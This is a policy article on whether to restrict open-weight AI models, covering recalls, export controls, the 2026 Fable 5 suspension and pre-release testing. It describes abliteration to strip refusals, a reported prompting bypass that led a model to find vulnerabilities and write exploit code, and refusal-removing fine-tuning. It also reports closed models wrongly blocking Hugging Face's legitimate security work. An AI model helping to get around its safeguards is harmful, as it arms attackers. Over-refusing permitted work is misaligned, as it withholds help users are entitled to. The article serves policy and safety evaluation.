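# Conditional limits on open-weight AI models: continued testing, recall, public safety and national defence

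## Open weights and the case for releasing them on conditions

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone may download, run on their own computers and change. Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all published such models. Other developers, such as Anthropic, let the public use their models only through servers they control. When something goes wrong, a company can repair or switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot do this to copies that other people have already downloaded. Some researchers and policymakers therefore want developers to publish the most capable models only after meeting stated conditions, so that testing can continue while somebody can still switch the model off. Opponents answer that such conditions would slow research and competition, and would prevent little harm where comparable models are already available to download.

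### Models, weights and safeguards

A foundation model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data so that people can adapt it to many tasks. During training, computers repeatedly adjust billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until its outputs come closer to what the developer wants. Once training ends, the weights determine what the model does with any input. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, points out that weights are expensive to produce. Someone who obtains the file of weights avoids that expense and needs only the hardware to run the model.

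Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples, at a small fraction of the original cost. A clinic might use it to teach a general model the vocabulary of radiology reports, and somebody else might use it to teach the same model to stop refusing dangerous requests. US officials had this second use in mind when they defined a "dual-use foundation model" in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a request for public comment from an agency of the Commerce Department, repeats the definition. It covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) that perform very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Under this definition,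 a model's behaviour at release is not enough to determine how dangerous it is.

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Some are refusals that the developer trains into the weights. Others are filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and staff who watch for suspicious accounts. A person who downloads the weights gets only the trained refusals, which can be removed. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a technique called abliteration, which strips the refusals out of a model, and reports that a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, returns more than 8,000 entries. Many of those models may be too weak to do much harm. Users can also weaken refusals by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's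 safety training while fine-tuning it for something else, and add that standard tests often miss the change.

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source", which traditionally means that the code, data and method are all public, so that others can rebuild the model from scratch. Many developers who call their models open withhold the training data or part of the code. This makes little difference to control, since the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model.

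### From hosted to open release

Developers can choose how open to make a model. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), gives Google DeepMind's Flamingo as a model that only its developer could use, OpenAI's GPT-4 as one that the public could use without access to its weights, and Meta's Llama 2 as one with public weights. Gated access, in which the developer gives the weights to approved recipients under agreed terms, falls between the last two.

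| Form of release | What users can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Internal only | Nothing, unless they work for the developer | Everything |
| Hosted | Send inputs and receive outputs | Filters, monitoring, accounts, updates, shutdown |
| Gated access | Approved recipients run, inspect and fine-tune the model on their own machines | Who gets the weights and on what terms, but not what happens on the recipients' machines |
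| Open-weight | Anyone can run, inspect, fine-tune and pass on the model | A licence, which is hard to enforce |

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) identifies the public release of a model's weights as the critical point, after which the developer can no longer update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down. Anthropic still had such controls when it found people using its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News, the company banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. Every part of that response depended on the model running on a system that Anthropic oversaw.

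The same control can hinder honest users. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use leading closed models, including Claude Opus, to investigate. The models' safeguards wrongly classified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models. Users of open weights also keep their data in-house, avoid dependence on one supplier and often pay less.

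Gated access is partly a compromise. Recipients can do real research on the weights, and the developer knows who they are. But only a contract stops recipients from copying the file, and if one of them leaks it, the model is effectively public. Licences on open models restrain users even less. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

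### The argument for conditions

A conditional restriction is a rule that bars publication of a model's weights until the developer has met stated conditions. The case for one rests on five premises:

1. Some of a model's dangers appear only after people have begun to use it.
2. The operator of a hosted model can then correct it, and nobody can correct all the copies of a published one.
3. A period of restricted access would reveal enough of these dangers.
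4. Holding the weights back prevents harm that would not happen anyway.
5. The harm prevented outweighs what research and innovation lose.

This reason for withholding a model's weights applies only if all five hold for that model.

There is fairly good evidence that dangers can surface late. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Canadian institute Mila, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe, as Zhang reports. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, the official record of a May 2023 hearing on AI, contains an older example. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified that the company had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, pointed out that OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT a month after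 the release, and that outsiders soon built Auto-GPT, a program with direct access to the internet and the ability to write source code. Tests of GPT-4 alone could not have covered Auto-GPT, which did not yet exist. Marcus described potential security risks but no actual damage, so his example shows that new abilities can appear after release, but not that they caused harm.

Hardly anyone disputes that a hosted model is easier to correct than an open-weight one. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter from the technology industry defending open release, concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. A recall may still remove copies held by companies willing or obliged to delete them, but not those on private machines.

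The weakest part of this case may be the claim that a period of restricted access would reveal enough, which is in tension with the claim that dangers surface late. The more a danger depends on millions of people trying things that nobody planned, the less likely a few thousand approved users are to run into it. Users of a hosted model also normally cannot remove its refusals or retrain it at will, as some of them will do once they have the weights. A trial on the company's servers would therefore miss much of what matters about an open release unless testers deliberately fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* makes the related objection that restrictions give up a benefit of public weights, which anyone can examine and test, including American security researchers and government evaluators. That leaves the trial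 period to catch dangers that are rare enough to slip past laboratory tests but common enough to show up among a limited group within months. Nobody knows how many such dangers there are. Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the world had not yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They reasonably warn against reading this as proof of safety, but the lack of such misuse also leaves few cases for checking whether a waiting period would have helped.

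If a rival has already published an equally capable model, holding back a second one changes little. The Stanford brief uses the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a release adds beyond what already exists, and in December 2023 it found the evidence for such a risk quite limited in many areas. The brief considered far weaker models than those of 2026, so marginal risk should be assessed again for each new model.

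The loss to research and innovation is just as hard to quantify. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy and had to infer their value from older work on open science and open-source software. Both this loss and the harm prevented change over time. A restriction that makes sense while a model is more capable than anything available for download may be pointless six months later, which favours rules that include a way to lift the restriction.

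### Conditions, bans, delays and disclosure

Unlike a conditional limit, a permanent ban gives a developer no way to satisfy it. In July 2026 reports circulated that some US officials were considering a ban on the use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejected the idea in a post that month, arguing that the people likely to misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. China has since proposed its own controls. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes draft rules that could require approval before the most capable Chinese models and their weights go abroad. The thresholds include 10^26 arithmetic operations of computing, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The consultation runs until 15 November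 2026. The rules would set a condition on export rather than on publication as such.

A voluntary delay binds only the company that chooses it. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release because of its cyberattack abilities, following a safety policy it had written itself, but it could have decided otherwise. Özcan and colleagues see it as a central gap that one company may judge a model too dangerous to publish while another may publish an equivalent model after minimal evaluation.

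Disclosure duties are legally binding, but they let the developer decide whether to release a model's weights. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they govern and reduce risk, and Zhang finds that governments have mostly limited themselves to this kind of transparency on weapons and cyberattacks. If the law required only that test results be published, a company could post alarming results and release the weights the same day. A testing requirement becomes a conditional restriction only when a bad result blocks the release.

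Supporters of open models can also favour conditions on their release. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting AI companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each only after it had passed an independent risk evaluation. Özcan and colleagues start from safety and arrive at a similar proposal, in which the degree of openness increases as developers show that the risks are under control. One way to do this is staged release, in which access expands in steps and the evidence is reviewed before each one.

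### An early call for a power to pull systems back

The idea that a regulator should be able to reverse a release predates the current dispute over open weights. At the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to name two or three rules they would impose. Marcus asked for three things: a safety review before wide deployment, like the Food and Drug Administration's; "a nimble monitoring agency" to follow systems after release, "with authority to call things back"; and money for safety research. In *Replies to Senate Queries*, his written answers from the following month, Marcus (2023) added that the companies should pay for inspections, such as random or periodic audits, and that the rules needed enforcement.

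Marcus was talking about AI systems in general and did not mention open weights in his answer to Kennedy. His second proposal works well only for hosted models, which an agency can order a company to take off its servers. Altman, answering the same question, proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licences. This too can work against a company that is still able to shut its model down. Once the weights are public, revoking a licence punishes the developer but does not remove the copies. Anyone who wants Marcus's safeguard for open-weight models has to rely mostly on the review before release.

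### Who favours conditions and who opposes them

Support comes mainly from researchers and organisations concerned with AI safety, such as Özcan and colleagues, and from the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society body whose 2023 guidelines advised against open release of the most capable models. Among the large developers, Anthropic is closest to this position. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The opponents are a broader group with more money. By 3 August 2026, more than 270 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Hugging Face, had signed the open letter against a ban and "premature restrictions". Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces that campaign to the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close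 to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost, and calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout. The Open Source Initiative also opposes restrictions, and Stanford researchers warned in 2023 that licensing and liability rules would fall hardest on open developers. The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests, since Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says that recent industry proposals would also require testing of the most capable models, including open ones.

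## What a recall can reach

European product law distinguishes withdrawal from recall, though people often call both a recall. *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the European Union's general law on consumer product safety, defines withdrawal as any measure meant to stop a product in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall aims to get back a product that consumers already have. If a heater turns out to catch fire, the maker withdraws it by stopping sales and recalls it by retrieving the heaters already in people's homes.

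People don't send software back, and the EU's AI Act allows for this. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of the Act's definitions, withdrawal means much the same as it does for heaters, but a recall can also consist of "taking out of service or disabling the use of an AI system". Both definitions remain in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act as amended in 2026. By this standard, a company that switches off a hosted model has recalled it, but a developer that deletes its open-weight model from a download site has only withdrawn it, because copies already downloaded still work.

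The Act's definition of recall fits open weights badly. It covers AI systems that "deployers" have, and people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities are not deployers, so taking a model away from a hobbyist would not count as a recall. A file of weights is also closer to what the Act calls a general-purpose AI model than to an AI system, and the European Commission has a separate power to recall those models.

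### Four tasks

Whatever the law calls it, taking a dangerous product out of use means finding the copies, telling the people who hold them, stopping the use and, usually, supplying a corrected version. Manufacturers of ordinary goods have some help. The product safety regulation requires them to mark their products with a type, batch or serial number, and European Union guidelines on the regulation cover how to inform consumers of a recall and which remedies to offer them. The table describes the same tasks for an AI model.

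| Task | Hosted model | Gated weights | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the copies | The operator knows where they run | The developer knows whom it approved, but not whether they passed the file on | Nobody has a list |
| Tell the holders | A notice to every account | A notice to every approved recipient | A public announcement |
| Stop the use | Switch off access | Demand deletion under the contract, then trust or audit the recipient | Ask people to stop, and ask platforms to remove their copies |
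| Supply a corrected version | Replace the model for everyone at once | Send new weights to each recipient | Publish new weights, while the old ones keep working |

A recall of open weights has to start by finding the copies, and the remaining tasks fail because the developer cannot do this. It can see how often people downloaded a file from its official page, but not who copied the file from them, or who compressed it, fine-tuned it and posted it under a new name.

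Owners also usually want to comply with a product recall. Someone whose heater may burn the house down wants to hear about it and get rid of the heater. The same would be true of an open-weight model whose fault hurts its own users, such as one that gets drug doses wrong. A hospital that learned of the problem would switch to the corrected version, and a public announcement might be enough to get most users to do the same. But someone who downloaded a model to misuse it, for example to write malware, has an incentive to keep it, and the recall notice will confirm that it does what he wants.

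In 2023, when policymakers were already discussing the recall of dangerous AI models, O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published *Deployment corrections*, which sets out what a developer would have to do. They expect some dangers to surface only after release, so they recommend that developers prepare a range of responses short of turning the model off. A developer can block particular users or admit only approved ones, cap the number of requests, filter the outputs, shorten the text that the model can process at once, remove its access to other tools, or forbid its use in high-stakes settings. Shutdown is the last resort, and ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it.

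O'Brien and colleagues had practical reasons for wanting milder options than pulling a model entirely. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up. Few other products depended on either. The researchers expected companies to become less willing to pull a model once customers had built it into their own services, particularly if a less cautious competitor could take those customers. They therefore advised developers to arrange fallbacks in advance and to reserve the right in their contracts to restrict a model.

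All of this assumes that the developer still controls access. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models such as BLOOM and Llama 2 from their scheme because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". Their first recommendation is that developers of the most advanced models keep control of access and take care where partners hold the weights.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

US government action in June 2026 tested the hosted column of the table. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

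At 5:21 pm Eastern Time that Friday, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter requiring it to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. As CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out, the letter did not order Anthropic to shut the models down for the public. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, within hours according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

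Access came back in stages. On 26 June, a second letter allowed a list of named organisations and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the list had around 100 organisations. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 the next day.

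The sequence matches the toolbox of O'Brien and colleagues quite closely. The government asked Anthropic to restrict a group of users. Anthropic could not identify the group, so it had to take both models off the market. It then readmitted those on an approved list, and finally restored general access with a better filter. If the company had been able to verify nationality, it could have begun by restricting only that group, and most American customers would have noticed nothing. A developer that expects such orders has to decide before release how much it wants to know about its users.

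#### What the two sides claimed

The letter gave no details of the security concern, which came from researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers of computing power. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Rozenshtein reports the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the administration reluctantly used the export control as a last resort against something that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

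Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of the exploit.

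The company was testing an accusation against itself, but its tests name the models, and anyone with the Amazon report could repeat them. If the results are right, the suspension took almost nothing away from an attacker, who could have used several other products that evening. The government still had some reason to worry. A bypass had turned up within three days of release, and Anthropic thinks someone will probably find a universal bypass eventually, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. A regulator who waits for proof of one may act too late. But the order rested on the narrow finding, and Rozenshtein, writing three days later, called the facts murky.

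There was no agreed scale for settling the argument. Anthropic has since begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two. An industry that writes its own scale has an obvious interest in setting a high threshold, but the government had not published one.

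The dispute ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says that the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases and that blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. According to the Financial Times, as cited by Engadget, the reason he gave was that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and deal with them.

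#### Whether the government had the power

Anthropic complied at once, but the order's legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, confidentially and without public consultation, that it now needs a licence to export something. It cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. The letter also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

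Whether Anthropic was exporting anything is a harder question. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a user of Fable 5 receives only answers, not the weights or the code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on large numbers of answers, a practice called distillation, so access gradually gives away the technology. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because the rules on releases to foreigners in the United States exempt finished programs, even though determined engineers can reconstruct source code from them.

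Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and considers its authority at least plausible, because an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself count as controlled technology. But he notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it. No court decided the matter. Legion, a legal technology company, sued the government on 23 June, but Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reports that it dropped its claims after the order was lifted.

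Rozenshtein calls model weights the cleanest fit for export controls, since they are the actual technology. But the Harvard essay notes that the regulations exempt software that has already spread widely, and Reddie observes that open-weight models have so far avoided export licensing because nobody can practically contain them after publication. Although weights are plainly exportable, a licence requirement for them is useful only while they are still secret. Hosted access is easy to switch off, but it is doubtful whether it counts as an export.

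#### Speed, reversibility and collateral damage

The suspension was about as fast as a recall can be. One letter took two products away from users worldwide in an evening. But it could not undo what people had already done with them. They kept any vulnerabilities they had found with Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June, and any answers they had saved for distillation. Anthropic had at least required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could check for past misuse. The order also depended on the company being American and willing to comply. A foreign operator with no American assets could have ignored it.

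The suspension was also reversible. If the government overreacted, customers lost access for less than three weeks, whereas no letter could have recalled weights published on 9 June. The government should still use this power carefully, because even a short interruption hurts people who did nothing wrong.

Legion's complaint gives one example. The company is American, but some of its software developers are Canadians who work from Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes its claim that it "lost the latest tool at the center of its development instantaneously", and that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential". A plaintiff has every reason to use such strong terms, but the harm does not sound existential. Legion had been using the tool for three days before the 18-day gap, and it could still use Opus 4.8 and other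 companies' models.

Customers with larger systems also had to find out where they were using the suspended models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, warns that sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents might be calling the models without anyone having chosen them, especially where the software switches to the newest model automatically. The firm told clients to trace these connections, check whether any supplier was still routing requests to the suspended models, and review their legal and contractual duties before moving work to a replacement. It also described the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, so few companies could have planned for it. Foreign customers also worried that the US government might issue another such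 order.

The order may even have slowed the repair. Rozenshtein pointed out that restricting Anthropic's foreign employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, and those employees were exempted only after two weeks.

Critics also objected to how the government had made its decision. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that an executive order earlier that month had expressly ruled out any mandatory licence or clearance for frontier models, and argues that the directive amounted to one. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute, but that a narrow bypass was no reason for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

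### Weights that had already spread

Such a letter would not have helped Meta in March 2023. The previous month it had released the weights of LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, to researchers whose applications it approved, for non-commercial use only. About a week later somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan as a torrent. People downloading a torrent fetch pieces of the file from one another's computers, so there is no central server to shut down.

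Even if Meta had written to every researcher on its list and all of them had deleted their copies, the torrent would have remained. Meta sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a code-sharing site, which took down a project offering a script for downloading the weights, but the weights themselves kept circulating. Within days of the leak, a programmer named Georgi Gerganov had published llama.cpp, a free program that could run the smaller versions of LLaMA on a laptop. By July Meta had published Llama 2 for almost anyone to download and use commercially, so there was little point in pursuing the first version.

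The leak is the main evidence against treating gated access as a form of recall. The more people a developer approves, the more likely one of them is to pass the file on.

WizardLM-2 is a clearer test of recalling open weights because its developer withdrew it so quickly. A Microsoft research team published the model in two sizes in April 2024 and took it down within about a day. The team explained that it had accidentally skipped toxicity testing, a check for abusive or offensive output that Microsoft required before release. By then people had downloaded the weights, and they soon reposted them on Hugging Face under their own accounts, as the licence allowed. Compressed and fine-tuned versions continued to appear after Microsoft's official pages were gone.

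A day is about as fast as anyone could hope to withdraw a model. Most dangers that testing misses would take weeks or months to come to light, which is a premise of the argument for conditional release, and by then a popular model would have far more copies and descendants than WizardLM-2 had. But Microsoft had called the model untested, not dangerous, so neither Hugging Face nor its users had much reason to suppress it. The case therefore shows how little a voluntary withdrawal achieves, but not what a legal ban would have done.

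O'Brien and colleagues imagined a scenario in which such a leak also forces another company to recall its own model. People use the leaked model, which is a capable one, to devise attacks on the filters of a more powerful model that the company hosts. The company cannot patch the holes fast enough, and nobody can recall the leaked model, so the company takes its hosted model off the market until it has trained new defences against the leaked one.

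### Download platforms and cloud providers

Some writers argue that the law can still reach a model after its weights are published. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wants the government to test open models before release and ban those that fail. He quotes the standard objection from Tony Peng, a reporter on AI, that weights spread around the world in minutes and a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that people still have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face, or run them on servers from companies like Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. He argues that a ban would push a dangerous model underground. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise holds that export controls can still work after publication,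 but only at the right chokepoints.

Most people find models through a few well-known sites, so an order to those sites would make a model much harder to come across. Under EU law this is a withdrawal, not a recall. Platforms would also have to recognise copies of the model. An exact digital fingerprint identifies an unchanged file, but it no longer matches once somebody compresses or fine-tunes the weights. A platform could instead compare the weights themselves, because those of a lightly fine-tuned copy usually stay close to the original's. That takes more work, and uploaders could learn to disguise the resemblance.

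Cloud providers can do something nearer to a recall. Many offer ready-made models, and they could delete a banned one in an afternoon, which would disable it for every customer using it through that service. But they also rent out bare machines, on which customers install whatever they like. Providers do not normally inspect the files on these machines, and many customers would object if they did, since keeping data private is one of the reasons people use open weights. To enforce a ban on rented machines, providers would have to scan their customers' storage or investigate suspicious accounts.

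MacCarthy compares such a ban with gun control. The comparison is weak on the most important point, because confiscating a gun takes it out of circulation, while deleting one copy of a file has no effect on the others. His comparison with child sexual abuse material is closer. Anyone can copy those files too, and governments still think it worth removing them from mainstream services, although they have never eliminated them. He also expects a banned model to become as unattractive to ordinary users as the trade in stolen credit cards or hacking tools. He is probably right, but people with criminal purposes still find what they want in those underground trades. MacCarthy concedes that foreign servers and companies are a real gap, and looks to cooperation with China to close it.

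#### Data-centre models and laptop models

How much the cloud matters depends on the size of the model. The memory the weights take up, in bytes, is roughly the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each, and users often compress them to 4 bits with a modest loss of quality. The figures below use this formula and leave out the extra memory a model needs while running.

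| Model | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | What can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters (the smaller WizardLM-2) | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 141 billion parameters (the larger WizardLM-2) | 282 GB | About 71 GB | A well-equipped workstation |
| 2 trillion parameters (a threshold in China's draft export rules) | 4,000 GB | 1,000 GB | Data-centre servers |

A common data-centre processor has 80 GB of memory, so the compressed 2-trillion-parameter model would need at least 13 of them for its weights alone. Few individuals own such a machine. Most would have to rent one, which involves a provider, a payment and perhaps a record of who used it. A large model can run slowly on cheaper equipment if most of the weights are kept in ordinary memory or on disk. That might be enough for a few questions, but hardly for automated attacks that need thousands of answers an hour.

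Partial withdrawal would probably work fairly well against casual users, for models of either size. These people might ask a dangerous question out of curiosity or anger, but they wouldn't spend a weekend looking for the means, and they mostly use whatever is easy to find. If Hugging Face no longer lists the model and no familiar service offers it, many of them will give up or use something else. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on whether the substitute is less dangerous.

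An order to the big American companies would barely inconvenience a determined user. Someone who downloaded a 7-billion-parameter model before the ban can run it on a laptop disconnected from the internet for as long as the machine lasts, and no platform or cloud provider would be able to notice. Someone who missed the original release can get a copy from a torrent or from a friend with a memory stick.

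To run a 2-trillion-parameter model, the same person has to find hardware. A ban would keep them off the largest American clouds unless they could disguise what they were running. They could still use foreign providers or stolen accounts, or buy very expensive hardware, but each option costs money or increases the chance of getting caught. A well-funded criminal group could manage it, and a foreign state that owns data centres would not be affected. The ban would most hinder amateurs working alone and small groups, provided that nobody had meanwhile used the large model's answers to train a small one with the same dangerous ability.

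Peng's objection that a ban would stop only legitimate users is therefore too strong, but a ban would stop those users most reliably. A company with auditors and a legal department would stop using a banned model on the day of the order, even if it was a security firm using the model to find security flaws in its own systems. An attacker who kept a copy would lose nothing, and would know that fewer defenders were still studying the model.

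## What testing can show before and after release

A developer needs to find out whether a model is dangerous before publishing its weights, because it can do little about copies once people have them. Testing continues after publication, often by far more people, because they can now download the model. But if they find a danger, the developer can only warn people about it, whereas it could repair a hosted model.

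### Who does the testing

The developer tests the model first. It has the weights, the training data and often a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and it can still retrain the model or delay or cancel its release. However, it is evaluating its own model and has a financial and reputational stake in the release.

Government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and outside groups the developer brings in, such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, can check that work. They have less to gain from a release than the developer does, but before release they see only what the developer shows them, for as long as it lets them.

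After release, anyone with the weights can test the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect regulators, researchers and civil society to check whether a model behaves as its developer claims. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is a joint publication of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Testers with the weights can attack the model with the same tools as a real attacker and study its internal workings, which a hosted model's interface does not normally permit.

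| Tester | What they can examine | What a bad result can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, before release | Weights, training data, versions without refusals | Retraining, delay or cancellation |
| Government institute or invited outsider, before release | Whatever the developer shares | Advice to the developer, or a refusal where the law gives an authority that power |
| Anyone, after release | The published weights, for as long as they like | A warning, and perhaps a corrected version that users may ignore |

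Outside testing is still useful because it lets careful users switch to a corrected version, defenders prepare for an attack they now know is possible, and the developer avoid the fault in its next model. OpenAI notes that others who use gpt-oss, its open-weight model, will "make and implement their own decisions about how to keep those systems safe". Criminals may therefore run the model without the filters that a hospital might add.

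When strangers find a bug in open-source software, the maintainers publish a fix and users install it. Like a recall, this depends on users wanting the fix, so it is a limited precedent for open-weight models, which attackers can also use and would not want fixed.

### Testing a model that users will change

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated the danger by reporting how often a model refuses unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, point out that this measures only the released version. The result can be misleading because someone who downloads the model can remove its refusals. On one of the study's tests, which uses long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, human experts score about 20%. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused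 to answer, but a copy that OpenAI had trained to comply and to do better at biology beat the experts.

A useful test therefore has to assume that somebody will remove the refusals, train the model for a harmful task and connect it to other tools. Tse and colleagues consider this kind of worst-case test necessary before an open release. They also want developers to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because no filter or account check will limit how people use it. They cite evidence that removing safeguards makes a bigger difference in larger models. A developer that extrapolates from tests of a small version may therefore underestimate the danger of the large one.

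#### Which attacker to assume

Testers also have to decide how skilled and well funded an attacker to imitate. Zhang wants them to settle this before the test, much as medical researchers register trial plans in advance. He describes an attacker by six attributes, each with four or five levels: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, existing infrastructure such as laboratories and computers, money and time. A test that allows a model five attempts at a task represents a different attacker from one that allows a hundred, and without a stated profile nobody can tell which result should cause concern.

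Zhang surveyed the published safety policies of twelve developers and found little consistency in the attackers they describe. Magic, an AI start-up, assumed a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Amazon's policy mentions a non-expert for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a moderately skilled attacker for cyberattacks. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not published comparable policies, although they have the least control over their models after release.

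His figures cover forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget, far more than almost any of those plots cost.

With open weights, though, the plotter's own budget may not matter much, because a well-funded team can alter a model once and publish the result for people with no money or skill to download. The team may not intend any harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains an open model extensively and releases the new weights, a case that OpenAI's test did not cover. A profile of the final attacker is therefore incomplete unless it also covers whoever might have prepared the model for him. Zhang's scheme could describe both, but it is still a proposal. He has checked it against criteria for a good classification,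 which does not show that tests built on it would predict misuse any better.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

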